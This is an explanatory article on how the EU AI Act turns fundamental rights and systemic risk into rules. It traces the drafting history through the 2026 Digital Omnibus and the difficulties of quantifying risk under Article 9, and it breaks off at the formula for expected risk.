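# Turning fundamental rights and systemic risk into workable rules under the EU AI Act

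## What the Act protects and how it is built

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start in stages up to August 2028. In July 2026 a second regulation, the Digital Omnibus, amended it. The two main aims in Article 1 are a better-functioning internal market for AI and a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the amendment left these aims unchanged. The legislators modelled the Act's method on the way the Union already regulates lifts, toys and medical devices.

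That method fits safety more easily than rights. An engineer can test whether a machine guard stops a blade by running the machine and pushing a probe at the guard, but has no equally obvious way to show that a hiring tool respects human dignity. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), roughly defines dignity as meaning that nobody should treat people as objects or dehumanise them. Its examples come from asylum procedures, such as questioning an applicant about sexual practices or imposing "tests" of sexual orientation. These practices are easy to condemn, but the examples give little help to the developer of a program that sorts job applications and discards most of them before a recruiter has opened any.

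### The Charter and its test

"Fundamental rights" in the Act means the rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The European Parliament, the Council and the Commission proclaimed the Charter in 2000, and since 2009 it has had the same legal value as the EU treaties, according to the legal article *What Is the Added Value of the Concept of the Essence*. *Recital 48*, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's binding articles, lists some fifteen rights that AI systems may harm, including dignity, privacy, data protection, free expression, education, workers' rights, the presumption of innocence and good administration.

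FRA identifies three concerns that apply to all uses: privacy and data protection, equal treatment, and access to an effective remedy. Which other rights are affected depends on the setting. A program that identifies an asylum seeker's dialect may affect the right to asylum, and a hiring tool may affect the freedom to choose an occupation (Article 15 of the Charter).

Developers and users tend to miss these more specific rights. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, FRA's researchers held 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts about AI uses in five member states. No interviewee in the employment field mentioned Article 15. None of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way; they looked mostly at data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risk. One organisation that used AI in employment had measured bias by gender and age but introduced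 no new process or policy as a result. The sample is small, and the interviews took place before the high-risk duties applied, so the findings describe the starting point and are not evidence of lawbreaking.

Most Charter rights can be limited to protect other interests, but only under certain conditions. Courts decide whether a limitation is lawful by applying Article 52(1), which FRA's *Article 52* page reproduces with the official explanations. Suppose a public employment agency wants to use an AI system to rank jobseekers for scarce training places, and to feed it their health records.

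1. The court looks for a legal basis. Some law must allow the interference, and that law must itself define how far the interference may go.
2. It asks whether the measure respects the essence of the rights at stake, a core that no public interest can outweigh.
3. It asks whether the measure genuinely serves an objective of general interest, or protects other people's rights, and whether it is necessary for that purpose. Would employment history alone produce nearly the same ranking?
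4. It weighs the gain against the intrusion. This is proportionality in the narrow sense.

A measure that respects the essence of a right can still be unlawful if it is disproportionate. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice found that a law on the storage of phone and internet records left the essence of the rights intact, but struck it down as disproportionate.

Engineers can help with part of the third step by training the ranking with and without the health records and comparing the errors. But they cannot measure whether leaving the records out justifies a two-point loss in accuracy, and the answer may differ for another agency with other applicants.

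The test also presupposes a public body. The Charter mainly binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. A firm that sells software for ranking CVs has no statute authorising it to interfere with anyone's rights, and usually no public objective to justify doing so. Under the Act, firms instead have to look for risks to rights in advance and reduce them. FRA counts any potential interference with a right as such a risk, whether or not a court would later find it justified. FRA adds that providers and deployers can assess that risk, but only courts can decide that someone has violated a right.

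### A safety law for products

EU product law divides the work of keeping dangerous goods off the market. Legislators write requirements in general terms, and standards bodies turn them into technical detail. The manufacturer checks the product against the requirements before sale, sometimes with an outside inspector, then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. Public authorities monitor the market afterwards and can order that a product be corrected or withdrawn.

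For a hiring tool, the duties start with Articles 9 to 15. The provider (the developer that markets the tool under its own name) must run a risk-management system, control the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, supply instructions, and make the tool adequately accurate and secure. A provider that follows a harmonised standard (a technical standard that the Commission has requested and listed in the EU's Official Journal) is presumed to meet the duties that the standard covers.

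The next step is the conformity assessment. For every use on the Act's high-risk list except biometrics, Article 43 requires providers to carry it out themselves, under a procedure called "internal control". A provider of a listed biometric system needs an independent assessor, called a notified body, unless it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. The maker of the hiring tool signs its own declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark, enters the system in an EU database and keeps the paperwork for ten years. FRA objects that self-assessment works only alongside independent bodies with enough money and expertise in rights, and that the public may never see the full assessments.

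An approach designed for goods may not work well for rights, even if every provider is diligent. A workshop test of a blade guard is still valid in the factory because the guard and the blade are the same in both places, but a CV ranker affects people differently depending on the vacancy, the pool of applicants, and whether the recruiter looks past the first page of results. The provider can foresee only some of these differences, which is why the Act also gives duties to the organisations that use a system.

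The machine guard now falls largely outside the Act. The Digital Omnibus removed AI in machinery from the direct scope of the high-risk rules, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains, and the Commission can now set AI requirements under the separate Machinery Regulation.

### Tiers and roles

The European Commission's *AI Act* page sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, and one employer could meet all of them.

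One of the Act's nine prohibitions covers software that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. *Recital 28*, on the European Commission's website, explains that the banned practices contradict dignity, equality and other Union values. Testing and paperwork therefore cannot make them lawful. A tool that filters job applications or evaluates candidates is high-risk because Annex III lists those uses, though a provider can sometimes claim an exemption. The annex also covers certain uses in areas including education, credit, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. A system can also be high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs third-party assessment. A chatbot that answers applicants' questions is subject to a transparency duty: people must be told that they are dealing with a machine, unless this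 is obvious. Similar duties cover deepfakes and other synthetic media. For the many remaining systems, such as a spam filter on the recruitment inbox, the Act adds little beyond a general duty to support staff's understanding of AI.

The Act sets separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, because a model that can write code, draft letters and screen CVs has no single use by which to rank its risk. Providers must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk, which is roughly a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models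 against attack.

Most obligations therefore fall on providers, including those based outside the Union that sell into it. Deployers, the organisations that use a system in their own work, have fewer. They must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority for it, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, and must tell candidates when such a system makes or assists decisions about them. Certain deployers, mainly public bodies, must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Importers and distributors must check that the provider has met its obligations.

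An organisation can move from one of these roles to another. An employer that uses a general chatbot to rank job candidates changes the system's intended purpose. Under Article 25, the employer then becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on a provider's obligations. Market surveillance authorities, most of them national, enforce the rules for AI systems, while the AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models.

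### Open norms and bright-line rules

Some of these duties rely on open norms, whose content someone settles when applying them to a particular system. Article 15(1), for example, requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". Others rely on bright-line rules, whose content the legislators fixed beforehand. Under Article 51(2), for example, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP, the unit developers use to count computation).

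The argument for bright lines is that they give certainty and save work. A developer can count the operations used to train a model and know whether it crosses the line without asking a lawyer, and the authority can check the same way. Legislators have to find the right line only once. Under an open norm, every provider has to work out what "appropriate" means for its own product, and providers of similar hiring tools may reach different answers.

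Open norms can suit individual cases better than fixed thresholds and stay useful for longer. A fixed threshold catches some harmless cases, misses some dangerous ones, and gives people a reason to stop just short of it. It also becomes outdated as better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation. The legislators expected this, so Article 51(3) obliges the Commission to adjust the Act's computation threshold when the state of the art requires it. The standard for "appropriate" accuracy can rise with the technology without any amendment, and it can differ between a tool that shortlists cleaners and one that scores asylum interviews.

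In practice, the Act combines fixed thresholds with case-by-case judgment. The FLOP threshold creates a presumption that a provider may try to rebut, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it. Article 9(8) sets no threshold itself, but requires providers of high-risk systems to define metrics and thresholds in advance and test against them.

How well an open norm works depends largely on who applies it. Article 52(1) of the Charter is one of the most open norms in law, and it works because a court hears both sides, gives reasons and binds the parties. Under internal control, the provider that wants to sell the product is the first, and perhaps the only, one to decide what is acceptable. FRA's interviews suggest that few providers have yet learned to assess this in a structured way. An open norm can be adapted to each case, but this advantage is worth little unless someone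 competent applies the norm, so the case for open norms is weaker here than in court.

### What applies in December 2026

Application dates are also bright-line rules, but legislators have already changed some of them. The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The dates below follow the amended Articles 111 and 113 and agree with the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

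| Part of the Act | Applies from | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First eight prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | Applies |
| Ban on AI systems for sexual images without consent and for child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Applies |
| Rules for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Applies, with enforcement since 2 August 2026; models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
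| Transparency duties (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 | Applies; the grace period for marking synthetic content from older systems ended on 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | Does not apply yet |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 | Does not apply yet |

The provider of a hiring tool therefore has none of the Act's high-risk duties for another year, although EU data protection and non-discrimination law already cover what the tool does. Even after that, Article 111(2) exempts a high-risk system already on the market before the new date until its design changes significantly. For systems intended for use by public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

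## How rights and systemic risk entered the text, 2021 to 2026

The European Commission's draft AI Act, proposed on 21 April 2021, had no rights impact assessment for deployers, no rules for general-purpose models and no category of models with systemic risk. It mentioned fundamental rights often, but mostly as something AI might harm. Over the next three years, the Council (the ministers of the member states) and the European Parliament turned some of that concern into duties, then gave up part of those duties in negotiations.

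### The Commission's proposal

The first purpose given in the draft's opening recital, which the European Parliament (2024) later printed beside its own amendments, was to make the internal market work better. The law also pursued "overriding reasons of public interest", including strong protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. That phrase comes from the case law on free movement, where it describes grounds on which a member state may restrict trade. The draft therefore treated rights, like health and safety, as an interest that can justify limits on a product. The recital also barred member states from adding restrictions unless the Act authorised them.

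The legal basis explains this order. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, published with the draft, the proposal rests mainly on Article 114 of the TFEU (the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union). That article lets the Union harmonise national laws for the sake of the internal market. Some member states were already considering their own AI rules, and the Commission expected requirements to diverge between countries, leaving firms unsure which ones applied to them. Only the rules on personal data, notably the limits on police use of live biometric identification, rested on Article 16, which covers data protection.

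In its draft, the Commission divided high-risk systems into safety components of regulated products and a list of stand-alone systems "with mainly fundamental rights implications". It set the same requirements for both, including for data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. It expected testing and oversight to help protect rights by reducing wrong or biased decisions in areas like employment and policing. It required much less of the organisations using these systems, called "users" in the draft and "deployers" in the final Act. They had to follow the instructions, monitor the system, and use the provider's information in any data protection impact assessment that other EU law already required.

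*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) compares the proposal with a leaked draft from January 2021, which went further on human oversight. The leaked draft required users to ensure that the people overseeing a system were free to disregard it "without any reason to fear negative consequences". In the published proposal, the Commission instead stressed users' discretion to organise oversight as they saw fit.

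The Commission's 2021 draft did not account for general-purpose models. It classified systems as high-risk based on their "intended purpose", the use for which the provider supplied them, a test taken from product safety law. A large language model has no such purpose until someone builds it into a product such as a hiring tool. The firm that built the tool would then have had all the provider's duties, although such a firm usually cannot inspect the model's training data or retrain it.

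### The Council adds general-purpose AI

The first proposed EU rules on general-purpose AI predate OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* reports that member states discussed a French draft on the subject on 17 May 2022. Their ambassadors unanimously agreed the Council's full text on 18 November. Ministers adopted it on 6 December, as the Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022) records.

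The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) extended the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that someone might use as a high-risk system or build into one. Because such systems lacked an intended purpose, Article 4b replaced that term with "possible use" wherever it appeared in the requirements. The requirements would apply only after the Commission had adapted them in an implementing act, a detailed measure on which member states vote. The Commission had to do this within 18 months of the law's entry into force.

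Article 4c exempted providers from Article 4b if they excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions, acted in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse.

BusinessEurope, the European employers' federation, objected that such broad rules contradicted the law's risk-based approach and would cut Europe off from general-purpose systems in high-risk areas. The objection had some merit, because nobody can list every possible use of a language model, and its developer can hardly check whether the training data are representative for a task it has never heard of. But the exemption in Article 4c made the rules much milder than the federation suggested, because many developers could have avoided them with a clause in the terms of use. The rules were more likely to fail by still leaving the hiring tool's maker to carry the duties alone.

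The Council strengthened some rights protections and weakened others. It extended the ban on social scoring from public authorities to private firms, and let anyone who suspected an infringement complain to a market surveillance authority. It also took systems out of the high-risk category when their output was "purely accessory" to a decision, an early form of today's exemption. It kept the Commission's opening recital word for word and added no rights impact assessment.

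### Parliament's two new articles

Parliament pressed for an impact assessment. When its two lead committees debated some 3,000 amendments on 30 June 2022, much of the discussion concerned fundamental rights, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments*. Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, as SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023) reports.

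Parliament rewrote the opening recital so that the law's purpose was first to promote "human centric and trustworthy" AI and to ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, with the internal market moved to the end of the sentence. It also added democracy, the rule of law and the environment to the list of protected interests.

Two new articles made this more concrete. Draft Article 29a required a fundamental rights impact assessment from every deployer of a system on the Annex III list, except in critical infrastructure. Before first using a tool for ranking CVs, for example, a supermarket chain would have had to write down what the tool was for, where and for how long it would run, and which groups it was likely to affect. It would have had to verify that this use complied with fundamental rights law, and set out the foreseeable impact on rights, the particular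 risks for marginalised people and any harm to the environment. It would also have needed a detailed plan for mitigating the harms, with arrangements for oversight, complaints and redress.

The chain would also have had to notify the national supervisory authority and relevant stakeholders, involve representatives of the people affected as far as possible, and give equality bodies, trade unions, consumer agencies and similar organisations six weeks to respond. Small and medium-sized firms could have skipped this step. If the chain could not find a plan to mitigate the risks, it would have had to leave the tool unused and inform the provider and the authority.

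This duty came closer than any other in the drafts to making an organisation's use of a high-risk system depend on the assessment. But the deployer judged its own plan, and the article did not say how much mitigation was enough. A chain that badly wanted the tool could have written a long plan, gone ahead, and waited to see whether an authority disagreed. The consultation might have been the better safeguard, because it would have shown the plan to people with a reason to find fault with it.

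Draft Article 28b dealt with "foundation models", Parliament's term for models trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. It applied to every such model, whatever its size and even if its developer released it as open source. Before release, the provider had to:

- identify, reduce and mitigate foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, with methods such as the involvement of independent experts, and document the risks that remained
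- examine its data sources for suitability and bias
- achieve "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity
- follow applicable standards for reducing energy use, once they were published
- document the model, set up a quality management system and enter the model in an EU database

Providers of generative models also had to build in safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

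Parts of this list were easy to check, such as whether a model was in the database, but others were not. Developers in 2023 had no agreed way to measure the interpretability of a large language model, so neither they nor an authority could have known what level was appropriate. Parliament responded by referring to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", but there hardly was one for interpretability.

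Civil society groups mostly liked the result. In *Big win for fundamental rights* (2023), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) welcomed the impact assessment for both companies and public institutions but warned that loopholes remained.

### How systemic risk became the upper tier

ChatGPT mattered most in the final negotiations. Governments and voters had seen from it what a general-purpose model could do, and by autumn 2023 few negotiators still wanted to leave such models to a later implementing act. In October, Parliament's team and the Spanish presidency, which negotiated for the Council, were moving towards a tiered system, with light duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for the most powerful.

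In November France, Germany and Italy opposed it in a joint paper, proposing instead "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, with no sanctions at first. Developers would publish model cards, short documents describing what a model can do and where it fails. The three governments argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, because the risk arises in the use. They also worried about burdening young European developers such as Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Talks stalled, and for a few weeks it looked as if the whole Act might fail over this point.

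The three governments were defending the Commission's original reasoning, which is sound for many harms. Whether a model discriminates against job applicants, for example, depends a good deal on how the hiring tool uses it. But the reasoning works less well for a flaw that starts in the model and spreads to every product built on it, because the model's developer can correct the flaw once, while hundreds of customers can only work around it. It fails for risks that arise without a downstream product, such as a model helping a member of the public attack computer networks. Parliament's negotiators also pointed out that self-regulation would leave the compliance work to smaller firms downstream.

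The deal of 8 December 2023 kept binding rules but divided them into today's two tiers, and only the upper tier includes duties to evaluate a model and mitigate its risks. The negotiators called the models in that tier models "with systemic risk". The term was familiar from financial regulation, and the Union had already used it in the Digital Services Act for risks that very large online platforms must assess. None of the three institutions had used it to classify AI models in their earlier positions. Whether a model falls in the upper tier depends on its capabilities, and the law presumes they are high enough if the model exceeds a computing threshold. The three governments' codes of conduct became codes of practice, which a provider can follow to show that it meets the binding duties.

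Much of what Parliament had added shrank or disappeared:

| Parliament's position, June 2023 | The Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Nearly all deployers of Annex III systems assess the impact on rights | Only public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers using AI for certain credit and insurance decisions do so |
| The deployer verifies that its use complies with fundamental rights law | No such step |
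| Most deployers involve affected groups and allow bodies six weeks to respond | No duty; a recital suggests involving them where appropriate |
| No plan to mitigate the risks, no use | No such rule |
| Providers of all foundation models mitigate foreseeable risks to rights | Only providers of models with systemic risk must assess and mitigate such risks at model level |
| All foundation models enter an EU database | No such duty |
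| Generative models come with a summary of copyrighted training data | Providers of all general-purpose models summarise their training content |

The supermarket chain no longer had to carry out an impact assessment. A public employment office using the same tool still did, although applicants' rights are much the same in both cases. Limiting the duty this way makes some sense if the aim is to focus on power that people cannot avoid, since nobody can choose a different welfare office, but a jobseeker in a small town with two large employers has little more choice.

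The "systemic risk" label also changed how the law treats rights at model level. Draft Article 28b would have required providers of all foundation models to deal with foreseeable harm to fundamental rights. The final Act includes fundamental rights in its definition of systemic risk, so only providers of models classified as having systemic risk must look for such harm at model level. If a mid-sized model tends to describe women as less suited to technical jobs, its provider has no general duty to assess or correct this unless the Commission designates the model as having systemic risk, and the providers of hiring tools built on it must find the problem themselves.

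The internal market also returned to the front of the purpose clause. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* records the final vote in March 2024 as 523 to 46, with 49 abstentions, and summarises the Act's purpose as improving the internal market and promoting the uptake of human-centric AI, "while ensuring" a high level of protection. This word order creates no duty by itself, but it may matter in court because the EU's judges interpret open-ended rules in light of a law's purpose.

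In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024), the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero credits Parliament with the impact assessment. He argues that the Commission had emphasised fundamental rights but failed to build them adequately into its risk model. The drafts support that judgment, but they also show that much of Parliament's remedy was missing from the final text.

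### Rights in a product-safety law

Legal scholars questioned the Commission's design within months of the proposal. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius traced much of the proposal's wording to a 2008 decision on product safety, part of what EU lawyers call the New Legislative Framework. That decision assumes that manufacturers are best placed to assess their products because they know the designs in detail. For medicines, by contrast, the EU requires a public authority to assess the product before anyone may sell it.

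Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius objected mainly to who would write the detailed rules. They called two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, arguably the most important actors in the proposal, although the draft named neither. A provider may in theory interpret the law's requirements for itself, but in practice following a harmonised standard is cheaper and safer. A standard on bias, for example, would therefore largely determine what the law requires on bias.

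The two scholars saw this as a participation problem. Consumer organisations lack the money and staff to follow technical committees, most groups affected by AI have never dealt with one, and Parliament has no veto over the resulting standards. Even reading a standard usually costs a few hundred euros.

They also saw a constitutional problem. EU case law, beginning with the *Meroni* judgments of 1958, limits how far the Commission may hand its rule-making power to private bodies. Harmonised standards have coexisted with that limit because, officially, they are voluntary and the bodies that write them do not make law. The EU's Court of Justice had already begun to doubt this view in cases about ordinary products, and the scholars warned that adding broad questions of fundamental rights might "plant a constitutional bomb" under the framework. They conceded that even a safety standard involves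 value judgments, such as how much risk is acceptable. Private rule-making was therefore already a problem, but adding rights makes it harder to present the resulting standards as purely technical.

Later work takes up the same tension. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the Act's repeated references to fundamental rights as unusual for a law of this kind. Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit call the Act a medley of product safety and fundamental rights, and doubt that the two combine well. *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) warns that every measure to protect a right other than privacy will apparently have to be balanced against the free movement of AI systems.

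That last reading seems too strong. Protecting rights is one of the Act's own aims, and the Charter binds the EU's institutions whatever the legal basis of a law. But harmonisation does limit how far member states can protect rights. Where the Act has settled what a provider must do, a member state generally cannot demand more, even if its parliament believes its citizens need it. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also raised the risk that the Act would displace legitimate national policy.

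The Union arguably had few alternatives to Article 114 TFEU as the main legal basis for the AI Act. It can legislate only where the treaties give it power, and the Charter of Fundamental Rights creates no new powers (Article 51). Article 19 TFEU allows measures against discrimination, but only if every government agrees. Article 16 covers personal data, so it doesn't extend to harms that involve no such data. Article 114 was broad enough for a general AI law and let the Council decide by qualified majority.

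The product framework also came with working institutions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that the Act is a module within that framework, designed to inherit its machinery. Under Article 74(1), for instance, "product" in the Market Surveillance Regulation now includes AI systems, so the powers that authorities already had over toys and lifts extend to hiring software. In 2021 the Commission thought supervision might need between one and 25 full-time staff per member state, depending on what each country already had. A new rights regulator would have cost far more. However, an office with only one extra employee is unlikely to find out whether a hiring tool discriminates.

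This reply justifies the choice of Article 114 better than it justifies the CE mark. The Digital Services Act is also based on Article 114, but it is not a product-safety law. It requires the largest platforms to assess risks to fundamental rights every year and pay for independent audits. So Article 114 did not force the legislators to let most providers of high-risk AI assess themselves. A better defence is that high-risk AI has far more providers than the few dozen very large services subject to the Digital Services Act's audit and risk-assessment duties. Many of those providers are small, and the Union had no agency that could have examined all their products before sale.

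A different structure would not have solved everything either. Mantelero calls the design of models for assessing risks to fundamental rights "the 'elephant in the room'" of the Act. An outside auditor or a dedicated agency would need, just as the provider does, a method for deciding how serious an interference is and how much mitigation is enough.

### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Act before most of its high-risk duties applied. Standards were late, guidance was incomplete and many member states had not yet set up their authorities. The Commission argued that firms would have to spend money on compliance before they knew what the Act required. It therefore wanted to tie the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support, but to start them no later than December 2027 and August 2028, the dates that now apply.

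This reasoning supports Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius. If providers could in practice work from the law's requirements, late standards would have been inconvenient but no reason to postpone the law. In 2021 the Commission expected the standards in 2024 or 2025.

Industry had been asking for a delay for some time. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, published an open letter that called for a two-year pause and complained of unclear and overlapping rules. Manufacturers also objected to having to comply with the AI Act as well as the safety law for their own products. The German government supported them, and the treatment of industrial machinery became the main dispute in the last negotiations.

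Civil society groups opposed the Omnibus as a whole. In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), European Digital Rights (EDRi) and eight other organisations, including Amnesty International and AlgorithmWatch, accused the Commission of relying on "reality check" discussions with industry and neglecting the advisory forum that the Act provides for. They also said the proposal lacked a robust impact assessment. For the original proposal, by contrast, the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board gave the first impact assessment a negative opinion in December 2020 and approved it only after the Commission had revised it substantially.

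The organisations would have preferred guidance, money for the authorities and practical help for firms. Their main fear was that companies would learn to attack an obligation between its adoption and its start date, turning implementation into "a de facto second legislative arena". They also thought the delay created a perverse incentive, because the exemption for systems already on the market rewards providers that launch before the new deadline.

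Parliament and the Council agreed on 7 May 2026 to replace the Commission's proposed flexible start with two fixed dates, which the Commission had proposed as outer limits. Providers can therefore plan with certainty, but the duties will start on those dates even if the standards are still missing.

Neither camp got everything it wanted on the other points. The Commission had proposed that providers who use the exemption from the high-risk list should no longer have to register their systems in the public database. The negotiators kept the registration, but the public entry no longer has to give the provider's reasons or the countries where the system is on sale. Machinery got its carve-out, but other products, such as toys and medical devices, stayed under the high-risk rules. Companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover below €150 million gained some of the relief that the Act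 had reserved for small and medium-sized firms, such as simpler documentation. More organisations may now process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. The deal also prohibited AI systems for non-consensual sexual images and for child sexual abuse material.

The impact assessment stayed in the text, although EDRi reports that industry pressed to remove or replace it. Deployers may now refer to parts of their data protection impact assessment where these already cover what Article 27 requires. The nine organisations accept this as a way to avoid duplicate work, but worry that some deployers will refer to the older document and do nothing else. In their experience, most data protection assessments concentrate on data security. Some harms to rights do not come from personal data, for example when an office automates a decision that a caseworker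 used to explain in person.

EDRi's paper is a campaign document meant to persuade members of Parliament to reject the deal, and its description of the EU as "a champion in a race to the bottom" is a political judgment. Its warning about timing is easier to check, because legislators did postpone most of the duties that protect people from high-risk systems before those duties began to apply. The rules for general-purpose models, which were not in the Commission's 2021 proposal, kept their original dates.

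## The risk-management duty and its technical standards

Article 9, the first of the postponed high-risk duties, requires the provider of a high-risk system to look for ways the system could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and to reduce those risks until what remains is acceptable. Makers of medical devices and machinery have worked this way for decades. However, the Act gives no method for measuring risks to fundamental rights and sets no level at which they become acceptable.

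### What Article 9 asks of a provider

A company that makes a tool for ranking job applications must first identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the tool as intended. The tool might mark applicants down for career gaps, which would disadvantage people who have been seriously ill. Recruiters might also treat the ranking as final and never open the applications near the bottom.

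The company then estimates and evaluates these risks. It must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as an employer using the ranking to decide whom to dismiss. After the launch, it must add what it learns from monitoring the tool in use and review the analysis regularly throughout the tool's life.

Under Article 9(5), the company must first eliminate or reduce risks through the tool's design, as far as technically feasible, for example by removing employment dates from the data. For risks it cannot eliminate, it must then add controls where appropriate, such as an alert when people with career gaps start to disappear from the shortlists. It must also give employers the information they need and, where appropriate, training. Before selling the tool, the company must test it. It must also consider whether the tool is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

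Article 9(3) limits the risk-management duty to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate through development, design or adequate technical information. For example, the provider of a system that ranks job applicants must address any prejudice the system has learned from an employer's old hiring decisions, but does not have to correct the employer's own prejudices.

Article 9 requires that both the risk remaining from each hazard and the overall remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable". It does not specify who makes this judgement, and for a hiring tool under internal control, the company itself does. Nor does it specify what may count in a system's favour. EU medical device law expressly lets a manufacturer weigh the remaining risks against the benefit to the patient, whereas Article 9 does not mention benefits.

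### Probability of what?

Article 3(2) defines risk by combining how probable it is that harm will occur with how severe the harm would be. The wording comes from engineering and suggests a calculation. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) find that each part of the definition has several possible meanings. They also note that the Commission has never presented a method for the calculation, either in its 2021 impact assessment or in its later guidelines.

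The first example is a weather forecast, where the same number can describe different events. A 40% chance of rain could mean that it rained at some point on 40% of similar days, or that it will rain for about 40% of the day, in which case rain before midnight is almost certain.

The same ambiguity affects the hiring tool. Say that it makes 100,000 decisions a year, and that in 1 of every 10,000 it rejects a qualified applicant because of a disability. Say also that 1% of the decisions concern applicants with a disability. About ten people a year then lose a chance at a job in this way, and the company could truthfully report any of these figures:

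| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| A decision picked at random is a wrongful rejection of this kind | 0.01% |
| A decision about an applicant with a disability is one | 1% |
| An applicant with a disability who applies 50 times in the year suffers at least one | 39.5% |
| At least one happens during the year | 99.995% |

The last figure is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)<sup>100,000</sup>. This figure and the 39.5% both assume that errors are independent, but software errors often are not. If something in a particular CV causes the tool to reject it wrongly, the tool may reject that CV every time. Fewer applicants would then be wrongly rejected, but some of them would be shut out of every job for which the employer uses the tool.

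The 0.01% is the least useful of these numbers, although marketing material would probably use it. Non-discrimination is a right of individual people, so the second and third rows are closer to what the law protects. The fourth shows that the company should expect to cause this harm. Gasiola and colleagues recommend that estimates cover several interpretations of the event instead of choosing one, which here would mean showing an authority the whole table.

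Even when everyone agrees on which event to measure, measuring it may require extensive tests, a search through huge numbers of user logs, or an attempt to trace harms far downstream, which small companies may not be able to afford. Rare events are also easy to miss. If the hiring tool's maker tests it on 1,000 randomly chosen applications, there is about a 90% chance that the test will find no wrongful rejections. A statistician who relies only on observed frequencies would then estimate the probability as zero, while a more cautious one would report the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, about 0.3%, which would allow for up to 300 cases a year. If the company instead ran all 1,000 tests on applications from people with a disability, it would find about ten wrongful rejections.

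### Severity without a unit

People can roughly agree on the cost of a broken arm or a stolen car, but Gasiola and colleagues give several reasons why they often can't do so for interference with a right. An employee whose employer secretly reads their data may lose no money and may only feel less free to act afterwards. The same interference can also be more serious for some people than for others, and one system may affect so many people that nobody can trace all the consequences.

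Courts sometimes award money for the violation of a right. In *Bindl v Commission*, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred to a third country. That sum compensated one person in one case and would be a poor estimate of what data protection is worth. It is hard to imagine any such figure for freedom of expression or the rule of law. In 2021 the Commission concluded that it could not quantify the Act's impact on fundamental rights in money.

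Gasiola and colleagues therefore suggest ranking harms instead of quantifying them. An assessor can often say that one interference is worse than another without saying by how much, and can sort interferences into a few classes from low to very high. Templates for rights impact assessments also use such scales. However, ranks can't meaningfully be added or multiplied. If "low" is 1 and "high" is 3, it does not follow that one wrongful dismissal is as bad as three unwanted marketing emails. Gasiola and colleagues hope that enough court decisions would reveal how heavily judges weigh one right against another, but such cases differ in so many ways that the weights would be hard to isolate.

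### Three ways to combine them

The simplest combination is expected risk. The assessor multiplies the probability of each harm by its severity and adds up the results:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

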